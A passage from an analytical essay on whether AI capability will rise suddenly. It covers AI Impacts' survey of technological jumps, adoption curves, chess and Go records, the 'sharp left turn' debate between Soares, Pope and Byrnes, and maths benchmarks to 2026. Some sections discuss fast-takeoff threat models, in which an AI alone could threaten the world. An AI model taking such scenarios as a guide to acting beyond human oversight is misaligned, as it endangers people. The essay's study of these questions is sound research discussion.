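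Grace noticed the same pattern elsewhere. In 14 of the 15 trends that changed pace sharply, a change coincided with a jump. This was a quick count, but it suggests that a jump is often the start of a faster stretch. The faster stretch can also end. The record height for a structure took 7,000 years to rise from five metres to 13. Egyptian builders then reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

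The survey gives two base rates for large, clear jumps. On average, a trend had one about once in a thousand years, which makes the chance in any given decade about 1 per cent. But such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. The share of progress is the better guide to whether AI will jump from a weak human's ability to a genius's, because AI may progress as far in a few years as other technologies did in centuries.

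Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. Four of the ten large jumps came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. But the researchers studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

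### When one steady trend overtakes another

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts measured this as a jump of 351 years' progress in the speed of crossing the ocean, although aeroplanes had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they were much faster than ships.

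Long-range missiles followed the same course. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to make the crossing was bound to be much faster than aircraft. The first successful test, in 1957, equalled about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. Similarly, the general part of Bostrom's imaginary AI suddenly overtakes its specialised part.

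The size of a jump also depends on which growth curve people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, completed in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of schedule if ships were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI that speeds up its own development might also grow faster than exponentially, so forecasters could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it had jumped.

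### Whether AI might be an exception

Large jumps may be rare because people put more effort into improvements that would be profitable. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times as useful once their bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but the guns would cost so much more that buyers would get little extra value for their money.

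The survey loosely fits this explanation. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting the doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The first transatlantic telegraph shows that a jump can be limited to some uses. For a message of 140 characters, the cable of 1858 brought an advance equal to over 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

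Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, contained a jump of ten years. In image recognition, AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) listed reasons why AI might be an exception and said she did not yet find any of them very compelling. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* singles out recursive self-improvement and a threshold in general intelligence, like Yudkowsky's missing last gear.

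Another reason on the list is that AI will compete with people. People do so much of the world's work that a machine might suddenly become far more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better, even if nothing in nature makes the human level special. AI Impacts replied that people differ in skill and tasks differ in what they require, so machines would overtake people at many different times. It would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters for almost every task.

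A machine may also need many separate skills before it can replace anyone. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive alone, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answered that people can often use part of a new technology before the rest is ready, as drivers already use computers to navigate. It accepted that this does not always work, because a human driver cannot use the quick reactions of a computer that steers badly.

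Several of these replies relied on jumps being rare. When AI Impacts wrote them, it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and it called the base rate "extremely low". The finished survey found 15 that clearly qualified, which weakens those replies. An advocate of sudden progress still has to explain why AI would be one of the exceptions.

Nuclear weapons are a possible example of such an explanation. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth spending heavily to build one. The American project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. AI companies have been increasing their spending for years, so a jump in AI caused by sudden investment is less likely. But someone could still discover a much better way to use the computers these companies have already bought.

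### How steady improvement can quickly replace a rival

The share of people who use a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last people switch. The simplest version is the logistic curve, f = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where f is the share who have switched by time t, m is the date when half have switched, and k sets the pace. The ratio of users to non-users is multiplied by eᵏ each year. Going from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies that ratio by 81, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

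Imitation is one cause of this S-shaped curve. If people adopt a technology after meeting someone who uses it, adoption is fastest when there are many users and many people left to persuade. But the curve can also appear without imitation, because customers have different needs and an improving technology meets those needs at different times.

Suppose lorries start ten times as expensive per mile as horses, and their cost falls by 5 per cent a year. The keenest haulier switches when a lorry costs 1.25 times as much as a horse, and the most reluctant waits until it costs 0.8 times as much. Although the cost falls at a steady rate, nobody switches for the first 40 years, and then everybody does within nine.

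The same arithmetic applies to a machine that crosses a narrow human range at a constant speed. If hauliers switched at costs ranging from four times that of a horse to a quarter of it, the change would take 54 years. A technology therefore takes over abruptly only if it improves quickly compared with the differences among its users.

Horses declined more slowly than in the first version of this example. In England, railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons over short distances. The number of working horses did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived, it had fallen below two million.

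Registered motor vehicles in the United States multiplied about twentyfold between 1910 and 1920, but horses and mules took about 40 years to almost disappear from farm work. The country had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, 470,000 in 1910, 9.2 million in 1920 and 26.7 million in 1930. Its farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, about 19 million in 1930, nearly eight million in 1950 and about three million by 1960.

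Refrigerators spread faster, from about 8 per cent of American households in 1930 to 44 per cent in 1940. At that pace, going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about 20 years. A logistic curve through the two figures reaches 88 per cent in 1950. The actual share that year was about 80 per cent, after factories had largely stopped making household refrigerators during the war.

In *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared AI to the engines that replaced horses. Engines improved steadily for about two centuries, he wrote, but replaced horses suddenly. He gave a much faster example from his own job. He and other experienced staff had been answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Then Anthropic's AI, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80 per cent of the questions people used to ask Jones had disappeared,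 and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

This change was unusually easy, and it took place at the company that makes Claude. Nobody had to buy new equipment, and a colleague who doubted an answer could still ask a person. Claude was also answering more than seven times as many questions as the staff ever had, so most of its work did not replace anyone's.

### Chess ratings and chess results

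Jones also used the example of chess, where he said programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, so that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 could expect to lose 90 per cent in 2010.

The Elo formula implies a slower change. A player with an expected score of 10 per cent is rated about 382 points (400 × log₁₀(9)) below the opponent, and one with an expected score of 90 per cent is rated about 382 points above. To go from 10 to 90 per cent, a program therefore needs to gain about 763 points, which takes roughly 15 years at 50 points a year. Doing so in ten years would require about 76 points a year.

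Jones's figure of 50 points a year is about right. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play one another. Its list starts in 1984 with a best rating of 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2,902 for 2006 and 3,558 for July 2020. The average gain from 1984 to 2020 was about 54 points a year.

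The top rating was 3,586 in November 2024 (Adrien, 2024), only 28 points higher than four years earlier. That is a gain of about seven points a year, so progress on this list seems to have slowed sharply, although Adrien describes the progress of chess programs as linear. This may be partly because the best programs draw many of their games against one another, which makes it hard for any of them to pull ahead.

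Against a grandmaster rated 2,600, a program would score 10 per cent if it were rated 2,218 and 90 per cent if it were rated 2,982. By linear interpolation between the Swedish ratings, programs reached the lower rating in 1994 and the higher one in 2007, between 13 and 14 years later. These dates are rough, because Elo ratings from separate groups of players are not strictly comparable.

Games against people also suggest that Jones put the change too late. In 2000, a typical grandmaster could not have expected to win 90 per cent of games against the best programs. In the Harvard Cup, a contest between grandmasters and computers, the computers scored 16 per cent in 1989 and 35 per cent in 1995. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2002 Deep Fritz, a program that ran on commercially available computers, drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion.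 In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won nine games and drew one in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

Jones's main point still holds after these corrections. Programs took less than two decades to go from losing most games against grandmasters to winning most of them, although they took about half a century to get from beginner level to the top of the human range. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018.

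The largest jump in that record, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, partly because the association had started using faster computers. At 50 points a year, that is 200 points, enough to take a program from evenly matched with a champion to an expected score of 76 per cent. An advance can therefore determine whether people or machines are better even when it is much too small to count as a discontinuity.

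Match results can also hide progress. In the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, computers scored 46 per cent against people in 1986 and 50.5 per cent in 1997. The programs improved by hundreds of rating points in that time, but the early tournaments included mostly local players, while the later ones included masters and grandmasters.

Machines have surpassed human chess players without replacing them. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that a phone can now play at grandmaster level. People still want to play against and watch other people. Horses were replaced because their owners mostly wanted the work done, and had little reason to keep a horse once its work was worth less than its feed.

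### What slows adoption

The histories of engines and chess programs make it plausible that AI could have sudden effects near human level. But engines and chess programs improved fairly steadily, so their histories are not evidence that AI's ability will rise steeply there. Even if AI transforms a profession within three years, it may have been improving at the same pace for the previous twenty.

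Occasional use of a technology can spread well before people depend on it. In the third quarter of 2025, a Gallup poll found that 45 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10 per cent used it every day. If daily use spread as fast as refrigerators did in the 1930s, it would take about nine years to go from 10 to 45 per cent.

Refrigerators and lorries are expensive, and owners often wait until their old ones wear out before replacing them. If owners replace a tenth of the remaining old equipment each year, replacing 90 per cent takes 22 years, even if everyone prefers the new technology from the first day. Software avoids much of this delay, which is how OpenAI could switch so much of its research computing to internal coding within months.

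Organisations may also have to change how they work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Factory owners gained most from them only after redesigning buildings laid out around a central steam engine. A company that uses AI may similarly have to decide who checks the AI's work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

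The tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit how much it can raise output. If AI does a share s of a job and the worker does the rest, the worker can produce up to 1/(1 − s) times as much as before. Output can double when s is 50 per cent, rise tenfold at 90 per cent and rise a hundredfold at 99 per cent. Steady growth in the share of tasks that AI can do would have modest effects at first and very large ones as the share neared 100 per cent. But if checking the AI's work takes 5 per cent of the time the whole job used to take, output can never rise more than twentyfold.

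Delaying a technology does not always make its adoption more gradual. If a law had banned lorries until they were cheap enough for even the most reluctant haulier, every haulier would have had a reason to switch as soon as the ban ended.

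## 2022 onward: the objection that learning within a lifetime is the right comparison

In 2022 the debate returned to human evolution. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that AI would take a "sharp left turn" and become good at many things its developers had never trained it to do. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that human ability rose sharply for a reason that does not apply to AI. They disagreed about whether training an AI is more like a species evolving or one of its members learning.

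### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, guessed that some team would eventually build an AI able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. It would probably need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

His evidence was that animals had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before one species, by building machines, sharply raised the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But people broke those records only in the last few centuries, long after human brains had stopped growing, so the sharp rise is better evidence of what accumulated knowledge can do than of a sudden change in the mind.

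Soares expected AI to generalise in this way because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as the same rules of arithmetic apply to apples and to people. He compared those lessons to a well that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough. He did not mean recursive self-improvement. He considered that possible but unnecessary, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

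This is a reason to expect many abilities to rise together, but a system could pick up the general lessons a little at a time. Soares said he was summarising his view and not arguing for it, so his case for suddenness rests mostly on the human example.

### Learning that death used to erase

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, distinguished an outer search, in which natural selection slowly changes genes, from an inner one, in which each brain learns during its own lifetime. The two fit together differently in animals, humans and AI:

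- Most animals: genes → a lifetime of learning → death, which erases nearly all the learning → slightly different genes
- Humans: genes and culture → a lifetime of learning → death, which erases only some of the learning → slightly different genes and a richer culture
- AI: code and human text → training → a finished model, which its owners keep and copy → better code and more text

Learning within a lifetime is far faster than natural selection. Pope assumed that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still gains over 100,000 updates a generation, so by this count it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

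On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference while each generation had to learn from scratch. Ability then rose steeply because knowledge had begun to accumulate, and no generation needed much better brains than its parents had.

AI developers have never had that handicap. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of tiny models with slightly different designs and then deleting them all. The large model starts with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to write down. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power to tune the design of GPT-4, its 2023 language model, as it used in the final training run. Even if it had, moving all the computing power used for tuning to the final run would only have doubled the power available for that run.

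Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which is a little like losing what a person has learned when they die. But training each leading model takes several times as much computing power as training the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so recovering all that work would save very little.

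The two sides match AI development to evolution in different ways:

| | In human history | In AI, on Soares's view | In AI, on Pope's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer search | Natural selection changes genes | Training adjusts the model | Researchers choose designs and settings |
| Inner search | Each brain learns | The trained model thinks and learns for itself | Training adjusts the model |

The fast inner search has barely begun if Soares's comparison is right, but if Pope's is right, that search has produced most AI progress for years and its speed is already reflected in the trend.

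Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought AI might speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time AI began to contribute more than people did. AI might also gather its own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human rise, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than anything before it.

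### Whether culture explains the human rise

Pope's conclusion depends on his explanation being right. Many animals learn from their parents, and chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn skills they could not have invented. By Pope's own estimate, a species that passed on just a billionth of what it learned would match the pace of its genetic evolution. Passing on knowledge therefore can't be enough, or several species would have advanced as rapidly as humans did.

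Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and keeps a share r of what it inherited. Knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − r) units, by the same formula as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. That is ten units when r is 0.9 and a hundred when r is 0.99. Knowledge keeps growing only if each generation keeps everything it inherited, or if people who know more also discover more. A species can therefore pass on its skills for a very long time without much progress, as the makers of handaxes did for around a million years.

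This still allows for a threshold in the mind. A small improvement in memory or language could have raised r from 0.9 to 0.99, which would have increased the eventual stock of knowledge tenfold. Pope's point about AI still holds, since developers do not have to discard what their models learn. But his claim that nothing else about the human rise needed explaining is too strong.

The essay won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered it in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to develop, people would have counted that against a sudden rise in AI capability, so the actual history must count at least a little in favour. He also thought that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resembled culture, since people too work out how to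 teach one another and create material to learn from.

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope called such a slow history close to impossible and put the disagreement in terms of probability. On Soares's view, the human rise was almost certain if minds in general tend to take off and almost impossible if they do not, so it is strong evidence that they do. Pope thought culture would have produced the rise even without such a tendency, so on his view the rise is not evidence for one.

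Someone who gives Pope's explanation a 50 per cent chance should take an intermediate view. For them, the human rise was twice as likely with a general tendency as without one, assuming that only such a tendency could have produced the rise if Pope's explanation is wrong. A person who began at even odds that the tendency exists should therefore move to 67 per cent. Anyone who says that evolution provides *no* evidence has to be nearly certain about a period of prehistory that researchers still dispute.

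### What models might still lack

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, replied to Pope in early 2025 in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He agreed that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. He preferred to compare the human genome to the program researchers write, and a lifetime's learning to the training run. But he thought Pope had explained only part of what makes culture powerful, since people not only share ideas but also weed out the bad ones and keep building on the rest.

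Language models could share ideas when Byrnes wrote, but he thought they could barely do the rest. A person who notices a mistake can permanently correct their belief, and the next edition of a textbook leaves the mistake out. A model could correct itself within a conversation, but its permanent knowledge changed only when developers retrained it.

Byrnes imagined a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though they were given no new information. An AI that could do this in every field could go far beyond human knowledge, so the head start that models get from human text does not rule out a steep rise later.

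Pope had stressed the need for new data. Byrnes answered that data are necessary, but that judgement about which ideas make sense drives and directs progress. In any science, some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This is good reason to think better judgement would matter a great deal, but it does not show that AI will acquire it suddenly. Byrnes himself expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

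Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that our ancestors' brains improved one small step at a time, and that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. It suggests that AI might lack long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and might improve abruptly once developers supplied what was missing. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another part of the supplement, adds that nobody could have found the human threshold by looking at primate brains from the outside.

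The supplement also suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough, because human brains are that much larger than chimpanzee brains. Its own figures make this less likely. OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold, or five successive quadruplings, from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The models improved enormously, but no single quadrupling is known to have produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. However, parameters are not equivalent to neurons, and a threshold could still depend on something other than size.

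### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Byrnes (2025) went further in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

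His figures are guesses, but they are far from those of most forecasters. He thinks a single gaming graphics chip could train and run a human-level AI of this kind, and that developers using more chips could train one in a couple of weeks. He expects that getting from the first version that looks relevant to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, implies millions of person-years.

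In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low from the moment the new method does anything impressive. Capability would then rise steeply even if nobody put in more effort, and self-improvement would shorten the rise only a little.

Byrnes's main reason is that this AI would not learn by imitation. Language models became useful early because they learned to reproduce what people already knew. A system that had to work things out for itself would seem useless for most of its development, and by the time it could do original intellectual work, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to going further. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more.

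One objection, based on Christiano's earlier argument, is that somebody should already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, though he cites Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as examples. The cortex proves that a better learning method exists, but researchers may not find the whole method at once. If the method has ten important parts and each makes an AI somewhat more useful, progress could be gradual even without imitation.

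Byrnes replies that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name a bottleneck that would let AI do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. His inability to think of one is weak evidence, because nobody has built such a system and, as he says, nobody yet understands how it would work.

Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines. The more original research they can do by the time a new method arrives, the smaller the step up from existing AI will be, even if the new method is much more efficient.

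### Why imitation might hold AI near human level

Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew of no reason for progress to slow at human level in particular, but training on human text may be one. A model that learns to continue human writing will tend to produce work about as good as that writing, and once it has learned most of what people know, it learns less from similar text.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that AI would become superhuman by learning mainly from its own experience. In mathematics, coding and science, they wrote, the knowledge that AI can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit", a line that Crouse (2025) quotes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*

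Yudkowsky denies that training on human text limits a model to human-level ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he points out that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Scientists, for example, can report a result they could never have predicted. His other example is a hash, a code that is easy to calculate from a message but practically impossible to turn back into one. Anyone with a message can write down its hash followed by the message, but a model that sees the hash first can predict the message only by reversing the hash.

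He is right that the training task has no built-in limit at human level. But the task may not produce superhuman skill, even though it would reward it, because a model can predict most text fairly well without breaking any codes. And a model that understands a subject better than an author may still write what the author would have written, because its training rewarded that. Developers need some other way to bring out its best work.

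Reinforcement learning is one such way. A model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pope describes a simple version in which developers collect a model's attempts, keep those that score well, train the next model on them and repeat. This cycle can go on for a long time in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof.

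Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect checker keeps the correct solution and discards the rest, so the next model trains only on correct work. This process does not depend on how well people can do the task.

Now suppose the checker also accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5 per cent of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, it keeps one correct answer and 50 wrong ones. If the next model copies that mixture, it will be right only 2 per cent of the time, and further rounds will not help because all its answers pass the checker. If the first model were right half the time, the same checker would keep 500 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and the next model would be right 91 per cent of the time. A flawed checker therefore helps more with problems the model can already solve than with those at the edge of its ability.

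Pope notes that most important fields have no reliable way to check answers. If an easy test could show which of two military strategies or scientific theories was better, the world would look very different. AI should therefore pass human level earlier in games and formal mathematics than in other fields, unless its skills carry over. Early evidence on whether they do was mixed. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that models trained on checkable problems had also improved on new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard that they became slightly worse at poetry.

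Training by imitation should take a model quickly to roughly human level and then help less and less. Learning from experience may start slowly, but there is no particular reason for it to slow down at human level. If developers begin with imitation and then add experience, capability could rise steeply, flatten somewhat and rise steeply again. The second rise would depend on how fast developers could check the AI's attempts, which takes seconds for some proofs and years for some medical treatments.

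### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Soares warned that little evidence would arrive beforehand. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass important thresholds without a sharp turn, but he did not say which thresholds. This makes his prediction hard to test in advance.

Pope's view is easier to test, because he sees no reason to expect sudden jumps in generality unless the training data broadens to match. If a modest design change produced a model that quickly became expert in several subjects missing from its data, that would be strong evidence against his view.

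Forecasts made before each training run would also help. Pope cites OpenAI's success in predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that engineers cannot predict a new model's specific abilities. Both claims can be true, since a model's average score can improve smoothly while a particular skill appears abruptly. If developers recorded forecasts for many skills, repeated large underestimates across unrelated subjects would support Soares's view.

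Developers could test whether models can accumulate knowledge by having a group of them work for a month, without human help, on a subject that has no automatic checker. They would then pass the group's notes to a fresh group and repeat. The models would have the ability that Byrnes thought they lacked if each group got further than the last, but not if errors piled up in the notes. Soares's view suggests that this ability will go from almost nothing to very strong within one or two generations of models, while Pope's suggests that it will improve about as steadily as other abilities.

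Byrnes's forecast would look much more likely if a small group matched the leading language models with a thousandth of the computing power and without imitating human text. He also predicted that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, AI would have reached that level without the simple core he thinks it needs.

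## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

If people differ as little as Yudkowsky's scale of minds implies, machines should move quickly from the level of a weak human to that of the best human. AI Impacts checked this in several tasks by looking for the dates when a program first performed like a human beginner and when one first matched or beat the best people. The crossing took decades in three board games but three years in image classification.

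### Board games and photographs

The last column of this table compares the years inside the human range with all the years from the first program to superhuman performance.

| Task | Enters the human range | Leaves it | Years inside | Share of the time to superhuman level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Nearly all |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 | 88 per cent |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Over 61 per cent |
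| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | At most 18 per cent |

The shares are lower if one also counts the years since machines passed the top of the human range. By 2020, chess programs had spent 78 per cent of their history in that range, and image classifiers at most 14 per cent.

All of these dates involve judgement. For chess, AI Impacts counted from 1957, when the first complete chess program seems to have played at about 800 Elo, the level of an adult beginner. That rating comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives no source for it. The end point is 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902. This was higher than Kasparov's 2,851, the human record at the time, and Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the record he set in 2014. Counting only to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would give 40 years instead of 49.

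AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the crossing from 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a draughts program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat him, so programs may have passed the best human somewhat later. By 2007 researchers had worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position.

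*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the strength of early programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. It puts the end of the crossing at May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

A crossing that takes 30 years can still end very quickly. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. Alexander once used this history as evidence that the human range is narrow, but in Grace's longer record Go programs had improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo.

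Image classification was quicker partly because AI Impacts had to use a narrow range. In the test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the lower end by testing five people, who scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81. The upper end was 94.9 per cent, the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images. AlexNet reached 84.7 per cent in 2012, and another network reached 95.5 per cent in 2015.

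Hardly anyone competes at sorting photographs, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice. The time machines take to cross the human range depends on how good the best humans are. In chess, for example, programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006. If the best human player had been only 400 points better than a beginner, programs would have crossed the range in about nine years at that rate.

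The result also depends on the choice of photographs. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that people still recognise objects better than models do in real-world applications, although models score well on standard collections. Judged by real-world applications, machines had not finished crossing the human range by 2015.

Two further cases resemble the board games. According to Korzekwa (2020), programs took about 20 years, from 1998 to 2018, to go from beginner to top professional level at the video game StarCraft. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers programs that look for this eye disease in photographs. The first, in 1996, caught 88 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 84 per cent of healthy eyes, while specialists averaged 82 and 95 per cent. Google's program matched the specialists in late 2016. Programs were therefore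 slow to close a small gap, taking 20 years by these dates, or about ten by Johnson's description.

### Why these crossings were slow

One explanation is that the human brain is badly suited to games like chess. Alexander compares it to a powerful gaming computer that can run only one game, so its owner has to build a calculator out of blocks inside that game. Human beginners may therefore play chess almost as badly as possible, which would explain why programs reached beginner level as soon as they could play at all. The chess record would then be weak evidence about abilities that brains evolved for. Alexander doubted this explanation because driving relies heavily on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

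A machine may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Its overall score may then stay in the human range for years, even if it never does any single part the way a person would.

The selection of tasks also favours slow crossings. As commenters on Alexander's post pointed out, people hold contests against machines only when both sides have a chance. Suppose machines take one year to cross the human range on half of all tasks and 30 years on the other half, with starting dates spread evenly over time. At any moment, 30 times as many slow crossings as fast ones will be under way. Tasks where machines went almost directly from useless to unbeatable, such as long multiplication, leave no record of close matches. A typical crossing may therefore be shorter than the decades that AI Impacts found.

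### Mathematics since 2021

Language models have moved through the human range in mathematics much faster than programs did in chess. In 2021, OpenAI gave basic word problems to children aged nine to 12 and to a model it had trained on thousands of similar problems. The children scored 60 per cent and the model 55 per cent, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

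The International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six problems worth seven points each, gives three comparable results:

- In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one below the gold-medal threshold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people first translated the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had nine hours for all six.
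- In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 points. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limits, as Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report. OpenAI's model also scored 35, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.
- In 2026, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, each scored 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

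The scores rose by one problem a year, but they understate how much AI improved between the first two contests, because the 2025 system also needed far less time and no translation. The scores cannot measure any further improvement after 2026.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder test, run by the research group Epoch AI. Its problems can take specialists several days. Scores there rose from about 6 per cent to 98 per cent in 14 months:

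| Date | Model | Version of the test | Problems solved | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Old | 3 of 48 | 1 to 15 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Old | 9 of 48 | 1 to 4.3 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 18 of 48 | 1 to 1.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 36 of 41 | 7.2 to 1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 40 of 41 | 40 to 1 |

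The o4-mini score comes from Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). The next two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the Fable 5 score. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

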